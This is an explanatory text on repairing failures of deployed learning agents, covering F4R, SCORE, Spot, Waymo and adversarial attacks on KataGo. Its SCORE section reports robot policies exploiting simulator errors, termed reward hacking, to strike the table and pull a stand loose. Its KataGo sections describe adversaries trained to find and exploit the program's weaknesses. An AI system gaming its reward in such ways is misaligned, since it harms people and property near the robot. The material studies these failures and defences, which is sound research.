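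Better inputs would solve the problem, but developers may not know what information is missing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the agent learn its blind spots and ask for help there. A person either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task. A second model learns from this feedback to estimate how likely each observation is to hide a situation where the agent's usual action would be a costly mistake.

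The feedback is ambiguous because the same observation may be harmless nine times and dangerous the tenth, so the method combines all the feedback on an observation before labelling it. It also compensates for the rarity of blind spots. The method relies on blind spots being linked to something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that can't recognise ambulances may still learn to ask for help around large white vehicles.

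In two simple games, this method predicted blind spots better than the alternatives tested, and agents could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. Corrections were generally more informative than demonstrations, because a skilled person may never enter the situations where the agent would make mistakes. On a real road, someone would have to answer in time, and an agent that asked about every large white vehicle would constantly need help.

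## Rebuilding observed failures in simulation

A failure in deployment can show developers a situation that their simulator left out. Instead of guessing which settings to vary, they can rebuild that situation, let the agent practise in it and release an improved version. The full cycle has seven steps:

1. Record the failure, including what the agent observed and did.
2. Diagnose the cause.
3. Reconstruct the scene in a simulator.
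4. Vary the scene, so that the agent doesn't just memorise one case.
5. Retrain the agent.
6. Test the new version on the failed case, on similar cases and on work the old version did well.
7. Redeploy it and record the next failures.

Suppose the warehouse robot skids near the loading bay and hits a shelf. A wet floor, a worn brake or an overloaded tray could each have caused the crash, so the developers study the logs first. If they blame the floor, they build a simulated copy of the loading bay with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Practice in that single scene might only teach the robot to slow down beside that shelf, so they also vary the friction, the load and the robot's position. If the brake was at fault, this training will make the robot drive more slowly in the loading bay without fixing the cause of the crash.

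### One automated version of the loop

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this cycle for a robot arm that handles objects on a table. The researchers started with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and fine-tuned it on human demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning only at the end of each cycle.

A fixed camera and one on the arm's wrist record each attempt, and a program checks whether it succeeded. If it failed, the software selects the frames where the images change most and sends them in order to GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images. GPT-5.5 has to identify the earliest visible mistake, because later ones may only be consequences of it. For example, if the gripper slips and the fruit lands outside the basket, the arm needs practice at gripping. The diagnosis names the object, the step that failed and the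 likely factors, such as the object's position, its friction or the lighting.

The researchers tested this on 80 failed attempts that people had labelled. GPT-5.5 identified both the failed step and its cause in 69 of them on the first try and in five more on the second. The remaining six involved small shifts in camera angle or changes in lighting. On a public collection of robot failures, the best of several models identified the right cause only 65% of the time, without any adaptation to the new data.

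Nobody has labelled the failures in deployment, so F4R checks each diagnosis by running the old policy in the rebuilt scene. If the policy succeeds there more than 70% of the time, the scene presumably lacks whatever caused the failure, and F4R tries again. After three rejections, it switches to broad domain randomisation.

This check catches simulated scenes that are too easy but misses those that are hard for the wrong reason. In a separate comparison, one policy put a cup in a bowl in all 20 real trials but in only 62% of simulated ones. F4R's check would have accepted that simulated scene as a copy of a real failure.

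To reconstruct the workspace, someone first has to film it once with a smartphone. Software converts the video into a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured blobs, which looks realistic from new angles. The robot arm then photographs each object with its wrist camera, and other software turns the pictures into a solid shape that can collide with things in the simulator. Reconstructing the workspace takes 25 to 30 minutes, and each new object takes 5 to 10. Cameras capture shape and appearance well but don't measure weight or friction, so the system has to estimate those.

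F4R then varies the factors that the diagnosis blamed and keeps the others fixed or nearly so. If there are *N* failures and *p*_i is the distribution of scenes built around failure *i*, the arm trains on their average:

*p*_F = (1/*N*) · Σ *p*_i, summed over all *N* failures

Each failure gets the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs or how much harm it does. This is reasonable when the failures are misplaced fruit, but the warehouse robot would spend as much time practicing how to avoid scratching a parcel as how to avoid hitting a person.

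Retraining has two stages. In the first, software adapts movements from earlier successful attempts to the new scenes and keeps those that work in simulation, 380 to 450 per task. The policy learns to imitate these together with the original real demonstrations. In the second stage, the policy trains by reinforcement learning in 256 simulated scenes at once, with a reward for completing the task, while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations.

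### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls, and putting a block in a drawer and closing it. They turned the objects by up to 30 degrees either way in the original conditions and by 30 to 60 degrees in the failure conditions, a range the original demonstrations did not cover. Lighting, background and camera positions stayed the same, so the extra failures probably came from the unfamiliar arrangements of objects.

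The table shows average success rates over the four tasks, with 20 trials per task in each setting. The evaluator judged videos without knowing which method produced them.

| Training | Original conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| New real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Broad randomisation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |
| F4R without the imitation stage | 76.25% | 32.5% |
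| F4R without reinforcement learning | 90% | 83.75% |
| F4R without real data in retraining | 85% | 86.25% |

For the second row, people spent an hour per task demonstrating the right movements under failure conditions and produced 24 to 48 usable demonstrations. Broad randomisation used the same two-stage training and the same amount of simulated practice as F4R, but varied the scenes widely instead of concentrating on diagnosed failures. Each method had one hour for data preparation, then 10 to 15 hours for training.

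Under failure conditions, F4R succeeded in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 62 for broad randomisation. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate is about 1 to 24 percentage points, so focusing on diagnosed failures probably helped, but perhaps not by much. The researchers used only one random seed, so another training run might give a different gap. On the drawer task, which the original policy failed in all 20 trials under failure conditions, F4R succeeded in 17 trials and broad randomisation in 16.

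F4R's advantage over new demonstrations depends on how much time people have, since more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. But F4R can reuse its reconstructed workspace and objects, so a later cycle with the same equipment needs only about 10 minutes of simulated data collection before training.

Reinforcement learning contributed surprisingly little to the improvement. Without the imitation stage, it raised success under failure conditions only from 26.25% to 32.5%. The arm earned a reward only for completing the task, so a policy that almost never completed it got almost no guidance. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 256 attempts will contain no success about 77% of the time. Imitation got the arm to succeed often, and reinforcement learning then added another 6.25 percentage points, or five trials out of 80.

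Dropping the real demonstrations from retraining lowered performance by 8.75 points under the original conditions but only 3.75 points under failure conditions. This is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new.

Yu, Wang and colleagues also repeated the cycle. Success at stacking bowls under failure conditions rose from 30% to 80%, 90% and 95% over three rounds, and success on the fruit task rose from 40% to 100% in one round and stayed there. In another experiment, success on the cup and coaster task fell from 60% to 50% after the first update, then rose to 90% after the second. With 20 trials, a drop of that size could be due to chance, but it's a good reason to test every update before release.

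The rebuilt scenes were only a rough guide to real performance. Across 24 policies on eight tasks, success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the two rates differed by about 20 percentage points on average, according to the published figures. In the bowl task, a policy trained on 30 demonstrations did better than one trained on 50 in simulation (78% to 51%) but worse on the real arm (50% to 80%).

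These tasks involved mostly rigid objects on a table. F4R's reconstruction has trouble with transparent, reflective and thin objects, and the researchers have not tested it on soft objects, moving scenes or mobile robots. A wet warehouse floor would therefore be much harder to rebuild than a rotated drawer.

### When the agent exploits the simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, illustrate this with a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. In reality a barrier blocks the direct path, and the arm has learned a slow route around it. The simulator leaves out the barrier, so with enough training there, the arm learns to go straight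 for the bulb. On the real table, it then hits the barrier.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. The researchers trained a starting policy for each of eight tasks on real demonstrations, then trained it further in simulation with an unconstrained reinforcement learning method. The extra training lowered the success rate on the real robot from 37.8% to 17.8%, even though the resulting policies succeeded in 61.8% of simulated trials.

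Some of the new behaviour was dangerous as well as ineffective. When the hand was supposed to push a ball into a goal, it struck the table hard and trapped the ball, a method that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. When screwing in a light bulb, it twisted so forcefully that it pulled the stand off the table.

The researchers call this reward hacking, but the fault was in the simulated physics. The reward correctly required the ball to be in the goal. Changing the reward might discourage one exploit, but another error in the simulator could produce a new one.

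One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), researchers collected data from Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and from a simulated copy, then searched for the simulator settings that made the two sets of data most alike. With their policies, the real robot then ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller. But this kind of tuning can only adjust settings that the simulator already has, so it could not have added the arm's missing barrier.

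Another remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the original demonstrations, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. When the robot had to pick up a cube, a small penalty allowed a dangerous strategy, while a large one preserved the original policy's mistakes. The best compromise raised the real-world success rate from 30% to 60%.

Yu, Huey and colleagues instead restrict the robot to its original policy's support, meaning the actions that policy could already produce, even if it rarely chose them. Suppose human drivers showed the warehouse robot a slow way round a corner nine times out of ten and a quick way once. A penalty for departing from the demonstrations would favour the slow way. A support constraint lets the robot take the quick way every time, but still prevents it from driving through a shelf that is missing from the simulator.

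Their method, SCORE, relies on a feature of the original policy, which turns random numbers into actions:

*a* = π_base(*o*, *z*)

Here *o* is the observation, *z* is a set of random numbers and *a* is the action. Different values of *z* give different actions in the same situation. SCORE freezes the original policy and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train a small second policy that chooses *z*. Choosing *z* alone limits the second policy to actions the original policy could have produced. In the main version, it can also add a small correction to the action, which loosens this limit slightly but gives the fingers more precision.

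The strict version succeeded in 79.2% of real trials on average, and the version with corrections in 89.9%. Corrections without the choice of *z* reached 59.5%. The averages cover eight tasks with 8 to 24 trials each, so the figures for single tasks are imprecise. Similar success rates in simulation can correspond to very different ones on the real robot. In the light-bulb task, unconstrained training and SCORE both succeeded in more than 99% of simulated trials, but on the real robot unconstrained training succeeded in three of eight trials and SCORE in all eight.

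A support constraint is less useful when the agent needs a skill that it never learned. The researchers took a policy trained to grasp bottles, which it sometimes pinched by the neck, and used SCORE to train it on a carrot in simulation. Its success rate at picking up a real carrot reached 67%, compared with 22% for a version trained only with bottles. A policy trained to grasp cups could not learn the task this way, because it had no pinching movement to build on.

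Demonstrations of mistakes and recoveries can teach some of these skills in advance. The researchers trained two starting policies for the cube task on equal numbers of demonstrations. One set showed only good grasps, and the other included misses and drops followed by another attempt. The two starting policies did equally well, so developers selecting only by success rate would have no reason to prefer the one trained on recoveries. After training with SCORE, however, that policy succeeded in every trial, while the one trained only on good grasps succeeded in 40%.

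SCORE's theoretical case also assumes that the simulator ranks policies correctly as long as their behaviour is possible in reality. F4R's bowl-stacking results cast doubt on this assumption. Both policies there had learned from real demonstrations, yet the one that scored higher in simulation did worse on the real arm. The two papers used different robots and tasks, so this does not refute SCORE's results, but restricting an agent to realistic actions doesn't make its simulated scores reliable.

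### What companies do with real failures

Boston Dynamics uses a similar loop for Spot, a robot that inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Spot walks using both a policy trained with reinforcement learning, which handles the parts of the strategy that are hard to program, and an older controller, which predicts the effects of the robot's movements. The company trains the policy in more than a million simulations with varied stairs, terrain and friction.

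When a test robot falls, engineers try to reproduce the fall in a simulator. If they succeed, they add it to either the training scenes or the evaluation scenes. Once the policy has practised a fall, that fall is no longer an independent test of how it handles surprises. Before a release, the company checks that the new policy improves on particular scenarios and does no worse on hundreds of others. It then runs the policy on an internal fleet that operates more than 2,000 hours a week.

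The loop leaves out falls that the simulator can't reproduce, however often they happen. Over time, the falls that remain may increasingly be ones the simulator represents badly.

Boston Dynamics reports that the upgraded Spot is "less likely to fall" but does not publish fall rates from before and after the change. Its test fleet is large enough to measure them. With the previous controller, Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls. If that average was 400 hours, the fleet would have had about 50 falls in ten weeks, and halving the rate would have reduced that to about 25. Even if the company published both rates, readers could not separate the effect of re-created falls from the effect of the new controller as a whole.

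When driving companies rebuild a scene, they also have to account for how other road users react to the car. If a simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, a recorded vehicle behind it may drive straight through it. Waymo (2026) therefore uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car, and describes this as essential for reinforcement learning. It also uses an AI "critic" to find undesirable driving, both in simulation and on the road. In 2025, Waymo had already described using the critic to identify weaknesses and the simulator for training and testing.

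The images have to change along with the traffic. A reconstruction made from a recorded drive looks realistic along the original route but breaks down if the simulated car goes somewhere the cameras never saw. Waymo's (2026) announcement of its World Model describes a generative model that fills in the missing views. Engineers can use it to change the route, the weather or the behaviour of other vehicles in a recorded drive. They can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, or create events that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

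This gives developers far more freedom to vary a failure than F4R's reconstruction does, but the new views are predictions and may be wrong. Waymo shows examples of realistic scenes but does not report how much training on them improves its cars' driving. Outsiders also cannot assume that a driving company uses simulated failures mainly for reinforcement learning. Tesla's *Article 39*, for example, describes the neural network at the core of its supervised driving system as learning to imitate good human driving.

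Waymo's simulation examples from February 2026 include a flooded residential street with floating furniture. Two months later, one of its cars drove into the San Antonio flood described earlier. Waymo had not reported whether the car's software had trained on generated floods, so the accident does not show that such training failed. To teach a car to stop at a flood, the simulator must represent how deep the water is and how it affects a moving car, as well as how it looks.

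## Whether fixing known failures prevents new ones

Retraining on rebuilt failures can make those failures rarer, as F4R's repeated rounds did for a robot arm. Developers hope for more than that. If each repair also prevents failures nobody has seen yet, trouble in deployment should gradually die out. This hope rests on three premises:

1. Failures come in families that share a cause.
2. An agent that practises some members of a family learns to handle the others.
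3. The families are few enough for developers to get through them all.

If a warehouse robot's failures fell into a few dozen families, such as slippery floors, glare and loose cables, developers could fix related failures together. After the robot skidded on a wet floor, practice on water would also prepare it for spilled oil. Once the developers had dealt with every family, they would have nothing left to repair.

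KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is an unusually good test of these premises. It learned to judge positions by reinforcement learning, in games against itself. Its training games have the same rules as its real games, so there is no sim-to-real gap. It is rewarded for winning, which is what its developers want. It also normally plays better than the best humans, so general weakness doesn't explain its failures.

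### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

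Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, and it learned only from its own moves, so training pushed it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

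The first adversary trained against KataGo won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, which stopped the trick. When they trained another adversary against the patched program, it found a completely different weakness.

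The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of its opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 network that used 4,096 visits per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits. The adversary was otherwise weak at Go, and amateurs could beat it.

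KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Each layer of the network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, which works for groups shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the totals might go round and count the same liberties twice. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Large rings under threat are also very rare in ordinary play, so a method that fails on them has almost no effect on KataGo's results in training.

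### What the repair achieved

In December 2022, Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games to start from hand-written positions that contained such rings. As Go players found more configurations that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

A participant in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* expected the repair to take months, because KataGo would first learn to judge rings about to be captured and only later the earlier moves that led to them. After the repair, the original adversary stopped winning altogether.

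Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the repairs prevented new failures by training new adversaries against the repaired networks. The table shows their main results alongside the earlier ones, as well as two other defences described below.

| KataGo version or other program attacked | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Games the adversary won |
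|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| May 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
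| May 2024 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

These percentages, such as 91% at 512 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits, can't be compared directly because more search usually makes a program harder to beat. Networks also differ in how well they play with the same number of visits. The December 2023 network needed only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, while the transformer network needed 32,768 to match top humans. The adversaries used 600 visits per move throughout.

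The compute figures for an adversary include the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 3,671 GPU-days in total (a GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day), but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. Adapting the attack took the remaining 293, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. The attack on the May 2024 network, for example, used a longer and larger ring. Wu had by then added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training, but KataGo was still vulnerable to the larger ring.

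In the gift attack, the adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. KataGo would normally have recaptured one stone, but Go's superko rule forbade this because it would have recreated an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary could then rescue a group that had looked lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbade. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, perhaps because the mistake becomes obvious within a few moves.

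### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair relied on positions that people had noticed and written down, and they made up a tiny share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough approach called iterated adversarial training. Starting from the 2022 network and the original adversary, they repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stops improving against that adversary.
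2. Train the adversary against the improved KataGo until it wins most games again or reaches a limit on computing power.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

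The researchers also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They started it from a version of the original adversary saved before that one had learned the ring attack, and gave it access only to the final version of KataGo. It developed its own kind of ring attack and won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another separately trained adversary also did well at 512 visits and badly when KataGo searched more. The nine rounds had therefore given KataGo some protection, mostly when it searched extensively.

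The defenses also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 network beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. That trade may be worthwhile for a safety-critical agent, but developers who look only at the repaired failures would not notice the decline.

### A different kind of network

If KataGo fails on rings because its network processes the board locally, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from any two points in one step. The program learned only from games against itself, without any special training on rings.

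The original adversary loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games against this transformer-based program at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table looks high mainly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's extra training took about 409 GPU-days.

Network design may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in one network and reported that the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original adversary. Wu's repair had also done well against that adversary, so the result is weak evidence of how the combined network would perform against a new one.

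Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play may be the underlying problem. An agent whose only opponent shares its habits rarely meets positions where those habits fail. Their transformer experiment does not establish this, since a deeper transformer might have avoided the weakness.

### Which premise fails

The ring attacks seem, at least to a human, to be variations of one attack. In almost every case, an amateur can defend by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring itself. A player who understands this defense doesn't need to relearn it when the ring gets longer or the stones inside it change shape.

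KataGo had to relearn how to handle positions that a Go player would count as one family, apparently because they were many separate problems for the network. If developers define families of failures broadly, there may be only a few, but practising some members of a family doesn't teach the agent to handle the rest. There may be far too many families to cover if developers define them narrowly enough for practice to carry over. The hopeful argument that fixing known failures prevents new ones needs a definition that keeps the number of families small and also lets practice carry over within each family. The KataGo experiments didn't produce one.

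Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, how firmly its stones connect, how many liberties each group has, and what lies inside. As a rough illustration, eight such features with three possibilities each would make 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of ring. Nine rounds of defence would cover very few of them unless what the agent learned in each round also worked against many other kinds.

This does not prove that fixing every failure is impossible. Nine successive adversaries, all descended from the same one, are a poor substitute for thousands of varied attacks. In CoinRun, agents did badly on new levels after training on 100 levels but well after training on 16,000. Tseng and colleagues found that producing new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against a known one. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could supply a large enough collection to train on.

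Image classifiers have a similar history, although most learn from labelled examples rather than through reinforcement. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine-learning security, describes how developers trained classifiers to withstand images that attackers had altered in a single step. Attackers got past this defence by altering images in several steps, and they also broke the defence that researchers developed in response. Each defence tended to work against the kind of attack that had prompted it but give little protection against others.

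### How later versions of KataGo have fared

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a lot since then. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers began using a larger type of network that month, and the project released its first transformer networks in July 2026. It began switching its training games to them in late August. According to the site, the transformers are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.

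The new networks' ratings don't establish whether they can withstand a new adversary. The site bases its ratings on about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, and a network can do well in those games while misjudging positions that the other networks also misjudge. The 2022 network was also very strong by this kind of measure. No one appears to have published a test of the transformers against newly trained adversaries, so any claim that they have or haven't solved the ring problem is speculative. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat was much weaker than these and had not been trained on hand-written ring positions.

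### Does the worst case matter in ordinary use?

One objection is that KataGo lost to an opponent built to beat it. The adversary could consult KataGo's network while searching for a weakness, and it kept searching until it found one. A robot may skid on a wet floor at certain speeds, but no opponent is searching for those speeds. The adversary's 56% win rate is evidence that a weakness exists and is easy to exploit, but not that it will affect 56% of games, or even one in 10,000, against people who are simply playing Go.

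This objection is largely right about average performance. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots has 100 failures a month. Ten common families of failure cause 90 of them, and 1,000 rare families, each appearing once in 100 months on average, cause the other ten. Repairing the ten common families cuts failures by 90%, which is a large gain for the robots' owners, even though the 1,000 rare families remain and an adversary could still make the robots fail at will.

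Progress then becomes much slower. Suppose the developers perfectly repair each rare family as soon as it appears. After a year, they will have repaired about 113 of the 1,000 families, and the failure rate will have fallen only from 10 a month to about 8.9. Almost every failure that year will have been of a kind they had not seen before.

A fleet ten times as large would at first have ten times as many of these rare failures, or 100 a month. It would also learn faster, and a year of perfect repairs would reduce the rate to about 30 a month. Each robot would be safer than in the small fleet, but the large fleet would still cause three times as many rare failures as the small one did at the start.

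People also probe systems deliberately. The ring attack took a lot of computing power to find, but Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers who discovered it, learned to carry it out without a computer's help. *Human games*, the researchers' online record, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a leading bot on a public Go server. He also beat the program Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits. Someone who wants to steal from a warehouse or block a driverless car has a similar incentive to look for a trick that works repeatedly and to tell others about it.

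Finally, a rare situation may become more common. A leaking roof multiplied the warehouse's wet trips by ten, and a company that takes its cars to a new city may find that an unusual road layout is common there. The adversary's win rates show how badly a strong agent can perform if the situations it handles poorly become more common, but they don't predict how often that will happen.

### Telling a general repair from a patch

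Developers need to keep some failures out of training to find out whether a repair has taught the agent to handle a family of situations or only the recorded examples. The choice of failures determines what they can learn from the test. If they recreate 100 of a robot's skids on wet floors, train on 80 and test on the other 20, they learn whether the robot can handle more wet floors like those, but not whether it can handle oil, ice or loose gravel.

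In the more demanding test, developers sort failures by cause before retraining and reserve all the failures from some causes for testing. They don't use those cases to train the agent or to choose between versions. The table gives invented failure rates for two repairs that an ordinary test could not distinguish.

| Test scenes | Before repair | After a patch | After a general repair |
|---|---|---|---|
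| Wet floors used in training | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Other wet floors | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Oil and gravel, withheld from training | 20% | 19% | 5% |

The patch is still worth releasing if wet floors are common. But it only justifies letting the robot back onto wet floors, so its owners should keep it away from oil and gravel. Waymo's June update may also have been a patch, since its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn.

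Where one family ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement, and developers who treat every slightly different puddle as a separate family can pass the test too easily. Tseng and colleagues offer a helpful standard they call human robustness. An agent lacks it if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over certain decisions without hindsight, would consistently do much better. If a person finds the withheld case no harder than the practised one and the agent still fails, as KataGo did on the larger rings, the repair didn't address what the two cases have in common.

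Developers already know about any family they withhold. To look for unknown ones, they can do what Tseng and colleagues did after the nine rounds and train a fresh adversary that played no part in the repair. They should report how much search the agent used and how much compute the adversary needed, because an attack that takes 5% of the agent's training compute is more worrying than one that takes 500%. If the adversary finds nothing, the agent has withstood only that method with that amount of compute. Once developers use the adversary's discoveries for training, they need another adversary for the next test, just as Boston Dynamics needs new falls once Spot has practised the old ones.

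For failures that arise in ordinary use, there is a cheaper check on how close the developers are to exhausting them. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much of a population remains unseen, puts the chance that the next failure will belong to a new family at about

*n*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of failures recorded so far and *n*₁ is the number of families that have appeared exactly once. If a warehouse has recorded 200 failures and 30 families have appeared only once, about 15% of the next failures should be of a new kind. The developers have to count failures of a single version of the agent, since repairs stop families from recurring. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same and that nobody is looking for new ways to make the agent fail.

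## Continuing training in the real world

When a deployed agent fails in a new way, developers can let it practise where it failed instead of rebuilding the situation in a simulator. For example, a robot that slid on a wet floor can practise on that floor even if nobody can say exactly why it slid, because developers don't have to model the floor's physics.

A simulator that simplifies the friction of a wet floor might also give the warehouse robot perfectly round wheels. Real rubber wheels flatten under a heavy parcel and wear down over months, so each turn carries the robot a slightly shorter distance. Developers could measure and model these effects one at a time, but driving in the real warehouse exposes the robot to all of them.

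Real-world practice is slow and risky, though, so developers usually still do most of the training in simulation and the rest in the real world.

### From the simulator to supervised trials

For the warehouse robot, the process might go like this:

1. Train the policy in a simulator until it drives well on simulated wet floors.
2. Close off a real aisle, wet the floor and run the policy there unchanged to see what goes wrong.
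3. Let the robot continue training in that aisle, with a supervisor present and limits on its speed.
4. Freeze the weights and test the new version on wet floors, dry floors and everything else the old version did well.
5. Install it on the whole fleet.

Developers can repeat this sequence every week, but training stops between rounds, and each robot runs a fixed, tested policy. *Physical AI* points out that collecting data in batches lets developers check independently whether each update has improved the real robot.

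Alternatively, an agent can keep changing its weights for as long as it works, which is attractive if conditions keep changing. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a simulated computer system that sends jobs to ten servers. If a job takes too long, the system sends a duplicate to another server, and the agent decides how long to wait before that happens. The best wait depends on the mix of jobs, which changed several times. The researchers measured the completion time that only 5% of jobs exceeded. For an agent trained in advance on a different mix, this time was 188% longer in one period and 38% longer in another than for an agent trained on the right mix.

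An agent that trained while the system was running adapted to each new mix, although service got worse while it experimented. But when the first mix returned, the agent had forgotten how to handle it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore let the agent experiment once for each new mix, saved a separate policy for each, and reused that policy when its mix returned. They had also tried letting the agent experiment a little all the time, but this produced poor policies and was hard to tune.

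This approach needs a detector that recognises when earlier conditions return. This is fairly easy in a computer system, where the detector can use the types of job and their arrival rate. A warehouse robot would have to recognise a wet floor, which it may be unable to do.

### How a critic can undo earlier training

Real practice can also make an agent worse. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Sim-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, describe a "downward spiral" that starts when a critic trained in simulation misjudges real outcomes. The critic learns by moving its estimate of future reward towards a target:

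target = *r* + γ · *V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, *s*′ is the state it has reached, and *V*(*s*′) is the critic's estimate of the future reward from there. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training also moves the policy towards actions the critic rates highly.

Suppose the warehouse robot learned in simulation that taking a wet corner at 1.7 m/s is a good idea, but on the real floor it skids. The spiral might then develop as follows:

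1. The critic still rates the fast corner highly, so the policy keeps choosing it.
2. The robot ends up sliding sideways. This state was rare in simulation, so the critic's estimate of its value is little better than a guess.
3. The guess enters the targets for the states that led to the skid, and the error spreads.
4. Training moves the policy towards whichever actions the critic now overrates, and the robot reaches more states that the critic can't judge.

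Real outcomes may eventually correct the critic, but by then the robot may also have become worse at dry corners, because the same weights control both. It can end up performing worse than when it left the simulator.

As and colleagues reproduced the spiral by training a simulated race car under one set of physics, then continuing its training under slightly different physics. The critic came to overestimate the value of actions in a large share of the states the car reached.

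To show when training should help, they use a bound from earlier work by Kakade and Langford:

*J*(π_N) − *J*(π_0) ≥ Σ E[γᵗ · (*A* − 2|*ε*|)], summed over all time steps *t* and all *N* policy updates

The left side is the total improvement in expected return from the simulator-trained policy, π_0, to the policy after *N* updates, π_N. On the right, *A* is the advantage, or how much more an action is worth than the previous policy would have earned on average. *ε* is the critic's error for that action. It counts twice because the critic's estimate may be too high for the new action and too low for the old one.

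If the advantage averages 0.10 and the error 0.02, each time step adds at least 0.06 before discounting. If the error averages 0.20, the minimum is −0.30. Performance won't necessarily fall by that much, since the bound describes the worst case, but improvement is no longer guaranteed. The average E covers the states that the updated policy visits, so the critic has to be accurate in the states the robot is about to enter, not just in familiar ones.

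### Why slower policy updates help

The bound treats each update as a complete switch to the actions the critic prefers. In practice, training changes the policy in small steps, and developers can control how large and how frequent the steps are. Under the simplest training rule, one update changes the policy's weights by

β · ∇(*Q* + *ε*) = β · ∇*Q* + β · ∇*ε*

Here β is the step size, *Q* is the true value of the policy's actions, and *Q* + *ε* is the critic's estimate of that value. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope, which gives the direction and rate of a quantity's fastest increase as the weights change. The first term on the right improves the policy, and the second distorts the update. If the critic overestimates every action's value by the same amount, the second term is zero and the error doesn't affect the update.

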